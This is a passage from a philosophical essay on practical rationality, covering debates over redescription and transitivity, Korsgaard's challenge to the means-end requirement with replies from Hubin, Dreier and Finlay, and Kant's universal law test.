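| Rome or mountaineering | Rome instead of mountaineering | Mountaineering instead of Rome |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering instead of home | Home instead of mountaineering |

A violation of transitivity requires a chain of preferences, such as A over B and B over C. No refined outcome appears in more than one row, so Maurice's choices between pairs can never form such a chain.

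We can also show this by assigning a utility of 1 to everything in the middle column and 0 to everything in the last column. The resulting ranking is transitive and yields every choice Maurice makes. The same method would have worked whatever he had chosen. There are eight ways to make three strict choices between pairs, two of which are circular, and after redescription all eight are consistent. The method would still work with ten options, which would give 90 refined outcomes in 45 separate pairs.

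Transitivity therefore no longer rules anything out, at least among practical preferences, Broome's term for those a person could act on. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

Kim describes an experiment by Fischer and colleagues (1999) that illustrates what we would lose if redescription had no limits. The researchers asked college students to choose between job A, with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days of holiday, and job B, with $36,500 and 5 days. Later they asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of holiday exactly as attractive as job A. Most students chose job B but then named a figure above $36,500, which implies that job B pays too little to make up for the lost holiday. They seem to have contradicted themselves. But without limits on redescription, we could remove the contradiction by treating job B in a choosing task and job B in a salary-setting task as different outcomes,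 even though it is hard to believe that any student cared about that difference.

Kim takes such results as evidence that people often construct their preferences for the task in front of them. Kim thinks the basic requirement of coherence applies within a particular decision, not across all of a person's preferences. To have consistent preferences over every possible outcome, someone would have to consider descriptions of the world too complex for any human to grasp. Kim therefore prefers to call people more or less rational, not simply rational or irrational. On this view, a man who prefers seafood when planning a holiday and steak when ordering lunch needn't have broken any rule. If Kim is right, consistency limits people's values even less than the axioms suggest.

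### Broome's two remedies

A moderate Humean needs some limit on redescription. According to Mamou, Broome offers two:

- A rule for individuating outcomes. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- A requirement of indifference. We may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but a person must be indifferent between two of them unless they differ in a way that makes a preference rational.

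Suppose looking like a coward can't make a preference rational. The first remedy then treats Hr and Hm as a single outcome, staying at home, so Maurice's preferences are circular again. The second treats them as two outcomes but requires Maurice to be indifferent between them. Since he prefers Hr to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to Hm, transitivity requires him to prefer Hr to Hm. He can't meet both requirements, so he is irrational under this remedy too.

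If the prospect of looking like a coward does make a preference rational, Maurice counts as rational under both remedies. Either way, someone has to decide which differences are worth caring about, and that is a judgment about the content of preferences. The second remedy makes this judgment openly, since it forbids a particular preference, such as preferring Hr to Hm, however well it fits with the rest of what Maurice wants. The first forbids the same preference less openly, by treating Hr and Hm as the same outcome.

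Neither kind of Humean can accept such a judgment. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion that the moderate "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

If this argument is right, anyone who accepts transitivity as a real constraint has already accepted that some preferences are irrational in themselves. But the argument doesn't establish which ones. A cautious list might include only preferences that nobody has, such as caring whether a researcher asks you to choose a job or to set its salary. A longer list might include the preferences of the grass-counter, or of Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. We would need a separate account of what is worth caring about to justify the longer list.

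### Choices that cannot arise

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, argues that if Humeans are right about practical rationality, decision theory must play a very large part in their account. He therefore has good reason to look for a limit on redescription that a Humean could accept. According to Mamou, Dreier proposes asking Maurice whether he cares about the difference between Hr and Hm, rather than whether it is worth caring about.

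The test is to have Maurice compare mountaineering with Hr, which is staying at home when the alternative was Rome. He can never face this choice, because the alternative to Hr is by definition Rome. But he can imagine a quiet weekend after turning down a trip to Rome and a weekend on the mountain, and consider which he would rather have. If he prefers the quiet weekend, then he is put off staying at home in the other case because he would have refused the mountain, and his choices make sense. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or noticed and didn't care how the options were related, his preferences are irrational.

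On this view, transitivity again rules out some preferences. Two people could make the same three choices, and only one of them might satisfy it. Dreier also doesn't have to decide whether it is silly to worry about looking like a coward.

The test requires people to have preferences about choices they can never make. The doctrine of revealed preference rules this out, because it holds that preferences consist in behaviour, and no behaviour could constitute such a preference. But Hubin had already given neo-Humeans a reason to abandon that doctrine. If valuing something is a state of mind, Maurice can value staying at home differently in the two cases even if he could never choose between them.

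In the first of Mamou's two counterexamples to Dreier's test, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. The difference that matters to her is between two ways of going to Rome. We have no reason to think she would prefer Hr to mountaineering, so she fails the test. Yet she seems reasonable, so passing it can't be necessary for rationality.

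The second counterexample, Alanis, shows that passing the test isn't sufficient either. She is just like Mauricette except that she does prefer Hr to mountaineering. She loves skiing, but not as much as the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks this preference doesn't justify her circle, because her feelings about Rome and home drive her choices.

Mauricette's case shows that Dreier's test, in this form, is too narrow. We can fix it by asking whether a person has any transitive ranking of the six refined outcomes that yields her choices. Mauricette has one: in descending order, Rome instead of mountaineering, mountaineering, staying at home, and Rome instead of home. Alanis's case is less damaging to the test. Her preference for Hr over mountaineering may not explain her choices, but it is consistent with them, and a consistency test should pass anyone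 who is consistent.

Mamou expects an amendment like this and objects that it demands too much. The six refined outcomes form fifteen pairs, but only three are choices that Maurice could face. He would have to consider the other twelve as well before he could defend a decision about his holiday. Mamou also complains that the test puts the burden of proof on Maurice and doesn't explain why he has such preferences.

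The objection about effort is strong if Maurice must carry out the test before he counts as rational. But a person can have consistent attitudes without checking them, just as most people have consistent beliefs about the layout of their kitchen without ever listing them. Maurice needs to make the comparisons only if someone challenges him, and then only the ones in dispute.

### Leaving the description to another theory

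Mamou defends the moderate Humean in a different way. Decision theorists assume that the description of a problem includes everything the agent cares about. In a standard example, someone bets money on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They assume that she cares only about the money, because if she also enjoyed the sight of a red ball, her enjoyment would belong in the description of the outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage made this explicit when he wrote that a description of the possible states of the world must "leave no relevant aspect undescribed".

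Maurice can describe his problem with three outcomes or with four, and he is irrational if three capture everything he cares about but rational if he needs four. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, and decision theory doesn't settle which one is. Mamou argues that moderate Humeanism is a claim about what consistency requires once we have a description. It therefore neither allows nor forbids Maurice's redescription, and Broome is wrong to say that it must reject his two remedies. We would need a separate theory of representation to choose the description.

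An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981) shows why someone might want to separate the two jobs. Participants imagine a disease that will kill 600 people. Most prefer a programme that saves 200 of them for certain to one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600. But when the researchers describe the same programmes in terms of deaths, most prefer the gamble to the certain death of 400. Theorists usually call this inconsistent. Mamou points out that this charge assumes that the two descriptions are equivalent for the people choosing, and that those people care only about how many live and die.

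A decision theory that doesn't depend so heavily on the initial description might seem to solve the problem. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version, the desirability of staying at home is an average of the more specific ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice gives 3 to staying at home without looking like a coward, 2 to Rome, 1 to mountaineering, and 0 to staying at home and looking like a coward. If q is the probability that he will look like a coward by staying at home, then:

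Des(home) = 3(1 − q) + 0q = 3(1 − q)

Home scores 3 and ranks above Rome when the alternative is Rome (q = 0), but it scores 0 and ranks below mountaineering when the alternative is mountaineering (q = 1). Maurice's preferences appear circular because his expectations change, while his underlying values stay the same. But this explanation works only because we included cowardice in the calculation. Mamou concludes that even with Jeffrey's theory, we need some way to decide which features to include.

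Mamou successfully rebuts the claim that the formal theory alone refutes the moderate Humean, but admits that an anti-Humean argument could still succeed at the earlier stage, when we choose how to describe the outcomes. We would need a theory of representation to determine whether staying home rather than visiting Rome (Hr) and staying home rather than going mountaineering (Hm) are different outcomes for Maurice. A theory that distinguishes them by what Maurice cares about will look much like Dreier's proposal, while one that distinguishes them by what is worth caring about will judge the content of preferences, as Broome's remedies do.

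A moderate Humean should therefore probably take Dreier's route, with the broader test. This approach is more demanding than it first appears, because it requires people to have attitudes they could never act on. But it lets consistency rule out some patterns of choice without ruling out any individual value.

### Nozick's further conditions

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick looked for conditions on preferences that go beyond the usual axioms. He did not reject means-end reasoning. As Hubin notes in *What's Special about Humeanism*, Nozick observed that most rival theories include Humean reasons as part of their own account. Nozick's question was what else rationality might require, and he proposed 23 conditions in all. Several of them concern what a person wants:

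- She prefers, other things being equal, to satisfy the requirements of rationality, such as transitivity.
- If she prefers one thing to another but wishes she didn't, she would prefer not to have this conflict, other things being equal.
- She wants to keep what she needs in order to make choices at all, such as being alive and being able to know her alternatives, unless she has a reason not to.
- If she prefers one thing to another for no reason, she is normally willing to switch to the opposite preference for a small gain.
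- She doesn't have a goal that she knows she has no feasible way to reach.

The first condition requires an agent to want to be consistent as well as to be consistent. A perfectly consistent person who hated being consistent would satisfy every axiom but fail this condition. The second condition allows the agent to resolve the conflict in favor of either side. A heroin addict who wishes he didn't want heroin could end his conflict by dropping the wish, though he may have good reason to keep it.

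Nozick's condition about life comes closest to judging a final end by its content. He thinks a person can have reason to prefer death, but that preferring it for no reason is irrational. He argues that the function of preferences is to guide choices, and a dead person can't make any. A Humean might reply that this function explains why we have preferences but doesn't determine what we should prefer. Someone who wants nothing that requires being alive has no obvious use for the ability to choose.

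Nozick's condition about small gains is mild. Suppose a man collects green bottle tops and can give no reason for preferring them to red ones. The condition allows him to keep collecting green ones, but it implies that if someone offered him a little money to collect red ones instead, he should normally be willing to switch. If no small reward could make him switch, his attachment to green would need a reason.

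Nozick presented his conditions as tentative steps toward a theory of which goals are rational in themselves. He accepted that philosophers had no adequate theory of this kind, and he did not think he had refuted Hume.

Hume imagines a man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. If this man gets his way, he will die too, so Nozick's condition requires him to have a reason for accepting his own death. He will answer that he avoids the scratch. On a desire-based theory this could be an excellent reason, since he wants to avoid a scratch more than he wants to live, but on a value-based theory it is a very poor one. We therefore can't use Nozick's condition to condemn his preference until we know which theory of reasons is correct.

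## Whether the means-end requirement depends on a categorical one

Amelia's reason to stop caring about her relationship with her mother and the case against the money pump both depend on the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Neo-Humeans usually treat this requirement as the one part of practical reason that needs no defence. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that it does need a defence, and that anyone who gives one will have to accept requirements on ends too. If she is right, nobody can consistently hold that reason governs our means but not our ends.

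### Korsgaard's dilemma

Suppose Nora wants her bad tooth treated and knows that only a dentist can treat it, but she stays at home because she is frightened. Most people would call her irrational. Korsgaard asks what principle Nora has broken and what gives that principle its authority.

Hubin quotes the central passage of Korsgaard's argument and sets it out as one dilemma inside another. Applied to Nora, it runs like this:

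1. It must be possible to violate a requirement of reason. Otherwise it only describes how people behave.
2. Suppose a person's ends are simply whatever she pursues. Nora pursued a quiet day at home, so that was her end, and she took excellent means to it. If she had gone to the dentist, she would have complied just as well.
3. So the means-end requirement is a real requirement only if a person's ends can differ from what she pursues.
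4. We could say that Nora's ends are the things she has reason to want. But then reason judges ends directly, which neo-Humeans deny.
5. Or we could say that her ends are what she "really" wants, whatever she feels like doing this morning. But then we must add that she ought to pursue what she really wants, even when she is about to do something else.
6. That addition is a claim about which wants to act on, and not about means. The means-end requirement therefore depends on a requirement of another kind.

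In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), Korsgaard supports the first step by distinguishing irrationality from error. A woman adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar that she thinks is vodka. She has made a mistake, but her action makes sense given what she believes, so nothing is wrong with her will. If everyone who failed to take the means to an end were mistaken in this way, the means-end principle would only describe how certain beliefs affect people. Telling Nora that she ought to see a dentist would then be predicting that she would go if she understood why she needed to, rather than advising her to go. The prediction would also be a poor one, since Nora does understand and hasn't gone.

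In the same lecture, Korsgaard explains why she is suspicious of the word "really". People sometimes say that an addict doesn't really want heroin, though in the ordinary sense he obviously does. Korsgaard thinks they say this because they already believe it is irrational for him to want it, and that they use "really" to assume this without stating it. She makes a similar complaint about theorists who claim to believe only in means-end reasoning, yet tell people to maximize the overall satisfaction of their desires. Doing so may require someone to give up something she badly wants, and the rule "take the means to your ends" doesn't give overall satisfaction priority over that thing.

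### Ends that nothing endorses

Hubin agrees that a norm must be able to require something people wouldn't have done anyway. He compares a trivial norm to the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who can't bear disobedience and so commands only what is going to happen. The king orders the prince to yawn when he can't help yawning. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king checks an almanac and promises to command one that evening, at the time the sun will set.

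But Hubin would amend Korsgaard's first step, because a person can follow a norm that he has no power to break. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger, but the shocks were fake. A volunteer who was concerned for the stranger and refused to press the button was following a norm against harming innocent people, even though he could not have broken that norm by pressing it. Hubin thinks the problem with the king's commands is that the king tailors them to what his subjects will do anyway. Korsgaard's argument survives this amendment, because anyone who reads Nora's ends off her behaviour is doing what the king does.

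Hubin answers by distinguishing ends, pursuits and conduct. Amelia provokes quarrels without pursuing them, and she pursues harmony only for the sake of a healthy relationship. Neo-Humeans can therefore criticise both what she does and what she pursues. If Nora values her health more than a quiet morning, they can also tell her that she is acting against her ends.

Korsgaard starts from the idea that a rule must be breakable, and then asks why Nora's values should outrank her fear. She doesn't start by demanding that a theory criticise ends for what they are, so Hubin's complaint that this demand begs the question has less force against her.

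Hubin's first answer to that question is that a neo-Humean already holds that people ought to promote what they value, so Korsgaard has only repeated the theory back to its supporters. He grants that this part of the theory isn't a means-end principle. It is his separate claim that reasons rest on the agent's own motivational states. He suspects that Korsgaard's real worry is where the reasons come from in the first place, and he states it as a conflict between three claims:

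- Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
- Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Ends are not rational or irrational in themselves.

Together these imply that practical reason supports nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly points out that if the only truth about reasons is that they pass from ends to means, there are no reasons to pass. Korsgaard avoids this result by arguing that reason requires some ends, and Hubin by denying that someone must have a reason for an end before it can give them a reason to act.

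He defends this with an analogy from the philosophy of law. Legal positivists hold that law is entirely a human product. A parking fine is valid because a council had the power to impose it, the council had that power because of a statute, and so on back to some basic rule. Hans Kelsen thought that we have to presuppose that the basic rule is valid. H. L. A. Hart thought that people accept the basic rule as the test of what counts as law, and that the rule itself is neither valid nor invalid. Hart compared Kelsen's view to saying that we assume, but can never prove, that the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

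Hubin treats a person's ultimate ends as Hart treats the basic rule of a legal system. Calling a visit to the dentist "rationally advisable" for Nora just means that it stands in the right relation to what she values. Her values are brute facts about her and don't need to be justified by a further principle.

This stops the regress, but Hubin openly concedes that rational advisability, in his sense, isn't an unqualified recommendation. He says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against what is rationally advisable for them. Legal reasons are similarly limited, since a man can admit that he has a legal reason to do something and correctly think it unimportant in deciding what to do.

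Nora can then ask why she should care today about what is advisable in this sense. Hubin can answer that the standpoint is her own because it consists of her values, but her fear is also her own. Neo-Humeans disagree about whether reasons rest on values, desires or preferences, and Hubin sets this aside as an internal dispute. But the dispute matters to an addict who values being free of heroin but more strongly desires to take it. Staying clean is advisable if reasons rest on his values, and injecting is advisable if they rest on his desires. If calling an action advisable only describes how it relates to one of these attitudes, he still has to decide which kind of advice to follow.

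Hubin's reply seems to defeat the boldest charge in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, that it is incoherent to treat the means-end principle as the only requirement of practical reason. His theory is consistent, but he makes it so by giving up the kind of authority that Korsgaard was trying to explain.

### Committing oneself to an end

Korsgaard traces that authority to what it is to will an end rather than merely want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that to will an end is to commit oneself to achieving it, or "to give oneself a law". If Nora has decided to have her tooth treated, she has committed herself to the treatment and to whatever it takes to get it, so she breaks her own commitment when she stays at home.

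On this account, willing an end requires making the commitment but not keeping it, so Nora can will an end and still fail to take the means. Kant added a similar qualification when he wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions". Without that clause, anyone who neglected the means would not have willed the end, and nobody could be irrational about means. Kant thought that imperatives of this kind needed no special discussion. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends his account of them against the suggestion that they depend on a categorical imperative.

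Korsgaard also thinks that a person who wills an end must see it as good in some way and believe there is a reason to pursue it. This is doubtful, because a man might plot a petty revenge while seeing nothing good in it, and he could still be clever or foolish about the means. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) starts from the fact that people don't always endorse the ends they pursue. He doesn't return to Hume, however, because he thinks beliefs and desires alone can't explain instrumental rationality. He argues that rational agents must also have a capacity for active self-determination. If he is right, the means-end requirement applies only to agents who can commit themselves to ends, but they don't have to judge those ends worthwhile.

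Korsgaard's second argument is that someone who always lets timidity, idleness or depression derail her never really wills anything. On this view, she is moved by one desire after another and doesn't exist as an agent. The encyclopedia credits Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver with the obvious reply that this gives Nora a reason not to fail every time, but no reason to go to the dentist this Tuesday, since one missed appointment won't destroy her agency.

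There is also a gap between needing some non-instrumental principle and needing required ends. Consider a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Let E be his intention to stay in power, B his belief, M the intention to kill, and R(…) mean "reason requires that …". We can state the means-end requirement in two ways:

Narrow scope: if E and B, then R(M)

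Wide scope: R(if E and B, then M)

On the narrow version, the ruler's determination to stay in power is enough to make reason require him to intend a murder. Most people find this absurd, and one way to avoid it is to say that only ends worth having generate requirements, which would support Korsgaard's conclusion. But on the wide version, reason forbids only holding the end and the belief without intending the means. The ruler can comply by giving up his aim of staying in power. Since the rule never requires him to intend the murder, his end doesn't have to be worth having for the rule to apply, and the rule could hold even if there were no required ends.

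The wide-scope rule also applies to every rational agent, whatever she wants, so in that respect it is already categorical. But as Foot pointed out about etiquette, a rule can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to comply. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a reason to be coherent. The encyclopedia reports Michael Bratman's view that coherence about means is part of governing oneself, which we have reason to do. Joseph Raz thinks that incoherence shows only that someone's rational capacities are working badly. Raz's view looks better in the case of a man who can't rid himself of the intention to kill his boss, because he seems to have no reason to pursue that end efficiently.

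### The Tortoise and the means-end rule

James Dreier, who proposed the test for Maurice's preferences, argues that neo-Humeans can accept one rule that doesn't depend on desire without accepting any others. He makes this argument in *Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives*, a chapter of Millgram's edited collection *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* (2001), by adapting a puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

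In Carroll's story, the Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle:

- (A) If two things are both equal to some third thing, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to some third line.

The Tortoise refuses to accept the conclusion (Z), that these sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and still refuses to accept Z. Achilles could add another premise, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, but the Tortoise could accept that too and still refuse Z. The Tortoise is unwilling to draw the conclusion, and no number of extra premises will change that.

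Suppose Nora is no longer frightened, but never intends the means to her ends. She wants her tooth treated and knows that this requires a dentist, but she doesn't intend to see one. If we persuaded her to adopt the end of being instrumentally rational, seeing the dentist would be a means to that end too, and she would ignore it as she ignores every other means. Giving her the further end of pursuing this new end effectively would have the same result.

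So a desire to follow the means-end rule can't be what makes it bind Nora. Dreier concludes that nobody can be receptive to reasons without accepting the rule, which gives it a special status. Morality seems different. If a callous man came to care about other people, his new concern would change how he acted, provided that he took the means to his ends. A desire can therefore substitute for a moral rule, but not for the means-end rule. This seems to give neo-Humeans a principled reason to grant the special status to the means-end rule and not to moral rules.

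Dreier goes further and concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons". The encyclopedia objects that this doesn't follow, since a disposition we need in order to respond to reasons needn't determine what the reasons are. The case of belief makes the objection persuasive. Nobody could argue the Tortoise into a conclusion, but it would be strange to infer that all evidence consists of arguments of the form he rejects. A footprint is evidence that someone walked past, even if the Tortoise won't infer it. Likewise, a father who never took the means to any end would never feed his hungry child, but her hunger might still be a reason to feed her, even if he didn't care about it.

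If there is a means-end rule, Dreier's argument makes it hard to see it as hypothetical. By Kant's test, a requirement is hypothetical if it would lapse once the person gave up the relevant aim. Nora could give up the aim of being rational, or never have had it, and the means-end rule would still apply to her. But this leaves open whether there are other rules like it.

Peter Railton draws another lesson from the regress: a sceptic who asks "Why should I be practically rational?" has already accepted the means-end rule, because she is asking what rationality would do for her ends. She therefore can't dismiss the rule as just one more end. But she might think of means-end rationality as a capacity she has, and ask why she should exercise it. Carroll's story fits this suggestion quite well, since the Tortoise lacks a habit of inference rather than a belief.

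In work from 2009, Korsgaard also uses the regress against some philosophers' view that the means-end rule gets its authority from a normative fact, that we ought to be coherent. She argues that Nora could accept this fact and still ask why she should apply it to her actions. If we answer with a second normative fact, she can ask the same question again. Korsgaard's opponents can reasonably reply that a normative fact just is one that requires something of us. If so, someone who sees that she ought to go and asks why she should hasn't understood the word "ought", though even someone who understands it may fail to go.

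### Is the hypothetical "ought" any less mysterious?

Many people distrust categorical requirements because they can't see what in the natural world could give rise to requirements that apply to us regardless of what we want. Hypothetical requirements look safer because they begin with something the agent already wants. Jean Hampton challenged this contrast in *The Authority of Reason* (1998). On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her challenge, the "ought" in a hypothetical requirement still needs an explanation even though it depends on the agent's ends, and it isn't clear that this "ought" fits into a scientific picture of the world any better than a categorical one does.

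A psychologist could establish that Nora wants the pain to stop, and a dentist could establish that a filling would stop it. It doesn't follow from these findings that she ought to get one. Anyone who believes she ought to is adding a requirement that applies to her whether or not she cares about being rational. If we accept such a requirement, we can't reject moral requirements simply because they would be strange.

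*Practical Nihilism* similarly describes Korsgaard as arguing on two fronts. She places instrumentalism between nihilism, which recognises no practical reasons, and more ambitious views that recognise categorical ones. She claims that any argument for moving from nihilism to instrumentalism can be turned into an argument for accepting categorical reasons too, and that any argument an instrumentalist uses against a Kantian can be used by a nihilist against the instrumentalist. Dreier's regress is the best candidate for an exception, since someone who merely ignores morality faces no similar regress.

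Such arguments can also lead someone who finds every "ought" equally mysterious to reject them all, as Hume did on the sceptical reading of his work. Hubin can respond less drastically, because a relation between Nora's values and a dental appointment isn't mysterious. Hampton's challenge works best against people who want the means-end requirement to be the only one with real authority.

### Finlay's doubt

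Finlay (2009), in *Against all reason*, suggests that there is no general means-end requirement to explain. On his account, it must be reasonable to expect people to comply with any such requirement, and it must be possible to violate it. He examines versions from Henry Sidgwick, Hampton and Korsgaard, and concludes that some meet one condition and some the other, but none meets both.

Two simple versions illustrate the difficulty. "Take the means to whatever you desire" is easy to violate, but nobody should expect people to follow it. A woman may want a BMW but be unwilling to do the kind of work that would pay for one, and there is nothing wrong with that. "Take the means to whatever you are wholly determined to achieve" is much more reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone could violate it. If someone knows what an end requires and does nothing about it, it is hard to believe that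 she was wholly determined to achieve it.

Finlay supports this second thought in *Motivation to the Means*, which starts from Thomas Nagel's question of why thirst, which makes people want to drink, should also make them put a coin in a slot. Nagel and Korsgaard think that a full answer has to mention our ability to recognise reasons. Korsgaard points out that we can imagine a creature that works out the means to its ends but isn't moved by what it learns. Finlay denies that the creature would really desire those ends. He argues that to desire something is to be motivated to bring it about, and that being so motivated consists in mental activity aimed at bringing it about. On this view, being drawn to what one takes to be the means is part of having the desire, so no separate faculty of reason has to supply the motivation.

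This is plausible for the thirsty man at the vending machine. It is less plausible for Broome's man, who intends to live but sits singing on the windowsill while the hotel burns. Finlay could say that the man no longer wants to live, or that he feels some pull towards escaping but a stronger pull against it. The second description suits Nora, who feels drawn to the telephone but is held back by a stronger fear. If so, she has the right motivation but fails to act on it, so she can break a rule about conduct.

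Is it reasonable to expect Nora to follow such a rule? She has decided on treatment rather than merely wished for it, but she isn't so determined that failure is inconceivable. Most human decisions fall in this range, where Finlay's two conditions seem easiest to satisfy together. He could reply that if Nora's fear is stronger than her desire for treatment, it isn't reasonable to expect her to act on the weaker desire. But this reply assumes that the strength of her desires determines what she ought to do, and Korsgaard asked why it should.

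Finlay accepts that people ought to take the means to their ends, but he thinks each desire creates its own requirement. A man ought to find a coin because he is thirsty, and Nora ought to ring the dentist because she has a toothache. Rationalists argue that, since a person ought to take the means to her ends whatever she desires, this "ought" can't depend on any particular desire. Finlay's alternative exposes a weakness in that argument. There could be a requirement for every desire without a general requirement behind them all, just as every person has a mother without there being one mother of everyone. Finlay still has to answer Hampton's challenge by explaining how a desire creates even one requirement.

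### Which theory has to defend itself

In *Instrumentalism about Practical Reason: Not by Default* (2016), Thomas Schmidt argues against treating instrumentalism as the theory to hold until someone refutes it. People often treat it this way on the grounds that everybody accepts the means-end requirement, while rationalists add further requirements about ends and so bear the burden of proof.

His opposition seems justified, because instrumentalists need more than what everybody accepts. A rationalist can agree that Nora is incoherent, and that a reason to save a life is also a reason to call an ambulance. It doesn't follow that the madman who wants a nuclear war has a reason to press his button, and most rationalists deny that he does. So instrumentalism removes some of rationalism's requirements but also adds a claim, that an end can give a person reasons even if there is no reason to have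 the end.

Some versions of that claim have an awkward consequence. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, points out that if adopting an end automatically gave someone a reason to achieve it, her practical deliberation couldn't, in a sense, fail to reach the right answer. She would be like the king with his almanac, since settling on an end would give her a reason to pursue it. Hubin's version avoids this by tying reasons to what a person values for its own sake, which she may get wrong when she decides what to pursue. But he still has to defend the claim that values give reasons, just as a rationalist has to defend requirements on ends.

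### One requirement and no particular end

If Korsgaard is right that the means-end requirement has authority over people whatever they want, then at least one requirement is categorical, and neo-Humeans could no longer dismiss other categorical requirements on the ground that none could exist. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Korsgaard's later view is that the means-end principle is merely an aspect of a categorical requirement, so anyone who takes the means to her ends is already meeting part of that requirement.

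The grass-counter easily satisfies this part of it, because he is committed to counting and takes the means. He sharpens his pencils, learns when the park opens, and does enough mathematics to pay his rent. The requirement would still apply to him if he lost interest in coherence, but it would only forbid him to intend to count while neglecting the means, and wouldn't be a reason against counting itself.

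Korsgaard's stronger conclusion is that there can be no requirement to take means unless some ends are also required. This doesn't identify the required ends. Someone who accepts it might think that reason requires us to pursue knowledge, our own happiness, or the good of other people, and she would need a further argument to choose between them. Korsgaard offers one for valuing humanity. If it succeeds, the grass-counter must also value humanity. He would have to stop counting to rescue a child drowning in the park pond, but he might be free to resume afterwards.

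## Kantian arguments that agency itself requires certain ends

Etiquette raised a problem for anyone who wants to show that reason requires particular ends, because a rule can apply to people regardless of what they want without giving them a reason to comply. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, Foot also imagines a club member who is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there. The secretary won't withdraw the rule against bringing ladies into the smoking room, but the member may have no reason to obey it.

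Foot thinks morality may be in the same position. She accepts that we use the moral "ought" correctly when we tell a callous man that he ought to care about other people, but she denies that this gives him a reason to adopt that end. She suspects that talk about the "binding force" of morality expresses a feeling left by strict moral teaching. Perhaps we can have this feeling when nothing binds us, just as a person can feel that she is falling when she isn't.

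Foot thought that moral people could see themselves as volunteers, like the citizens of Leningrad, who held out through the siege only because of their shared devotion to the city. She didn't conclude that morality was worthless, and she later abandoned the view that moral requirements are hypothetical. But her challenge remains, because a Kantian still has to explain where a requirement gets its authority if its form alone doesn't supply any.

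### Requirements built into action

Kantians usually answer with constitutivism, the view that some requirements bind every agent because meeting them is part of what it is to act. Korsgaard's 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, borrow an example from Aristotle, who describes a house as an arrangement of walls and roof that keeps the weather out. A builder whose roof lets in the rain has built a bad house, whatever he wanted. If action has standards of this kind, nobody can dismiss them as the club member dismisses the smoking-room rule.

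These arguments make it hard to explain how anyone can act badly. If meeting the standard is part of what it is to act, then someone who doesn't meet it seems not to have acted at all. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, replies that a person can attempt to will something without fully succeeding, just as a leaking house is still recognisably an attempt at a house.

She also sets out the argument by which Kant tries to derive a universal law from the nature of the will:

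1. When a person decides what to do, she has to regard the decision as her own. She can't regard anything outside her will as settling it, and Kant counts her desires as outside it.
2. The will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws, so the will must have a law or principle.
3. Nothing outside the will can impose that law, or the will would not be free.
4. The only thing left for the law to demand is that her principles have the form of a law.
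5. So a free will must act only on principles that it could will as universal laws.

In the fourth step, Kant concludes that a rule that binds every rational being must be a law because of its own universal form. Such a rule can't get its authority from a further rule. Suppose, for example, that God's command is the only reason we shouldn't make promises we don't intend to keep. The rule against making them would then bind only those whom God's commands bind.

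A critic might object to the second step, since a man who acts on every whim may still be following the laws of psychology, which aren't principles he has adopted. Korsgaard also puts the step another way, arguing that the will is practical reason, so it can't act for no reason, and that reasons come from principles. On this version, the man who follows his whims does have a principle, which is to treat whatever he wants at the moment as a reason.

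But this exposes a larger gap, which Korsgaard herself points out. The argument establishes that an agent must act on some law, but it leaves open what that law must cover. It might cover only the desires of the moment, or it might cover the interests of her whole life, in which case she is an egoist. Korsgaard uses the term "moral law" only for a law that covers every rational being. At this stage, the grass-counter could adopt "count whenever there is grass" as the law of his own life, and Kant's argument would give him no reason to change it.

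### Kant's universal law test

If the law does have to cover everyone, Kant can use this requirement to test maxims. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and it includes both her action and its purpose. To test her maxim, she imagines a world in which everyone acts on it. The maxim fails if she could not act on it successfully in that world, or if she could not consistently will such a world.

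In the *Groundwork*, Kant applies this to a man who needs money and knows that he can never repay a loan. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The man's maxim is to borrow money when he needs it by promising to repay it, although he knows he won't.
2. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises.
3. A promise to repay would then no longer get anyone a loan.
4. So the man wills to get money by means of a promise, and also wills a world in which promises don't get people money. He can't consistently will both.

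The man's lie may well work, but only because other people don't do the same. Kant isn't predicting that one lie will destroy the practice of promising.

The test doesn't exclude the man's end of getting money, which he could permissibly pursue by selling his watch. Korsgaard uses an example from Plato to explain what goes wrong. I might keep my own weapon because I want it, keep yours because I want it, or keep yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone. Only the second is wrong, yet it has the same purpose as the first and is the same act as the third. The fault must therefore lie in how the act and the purpose are combined.

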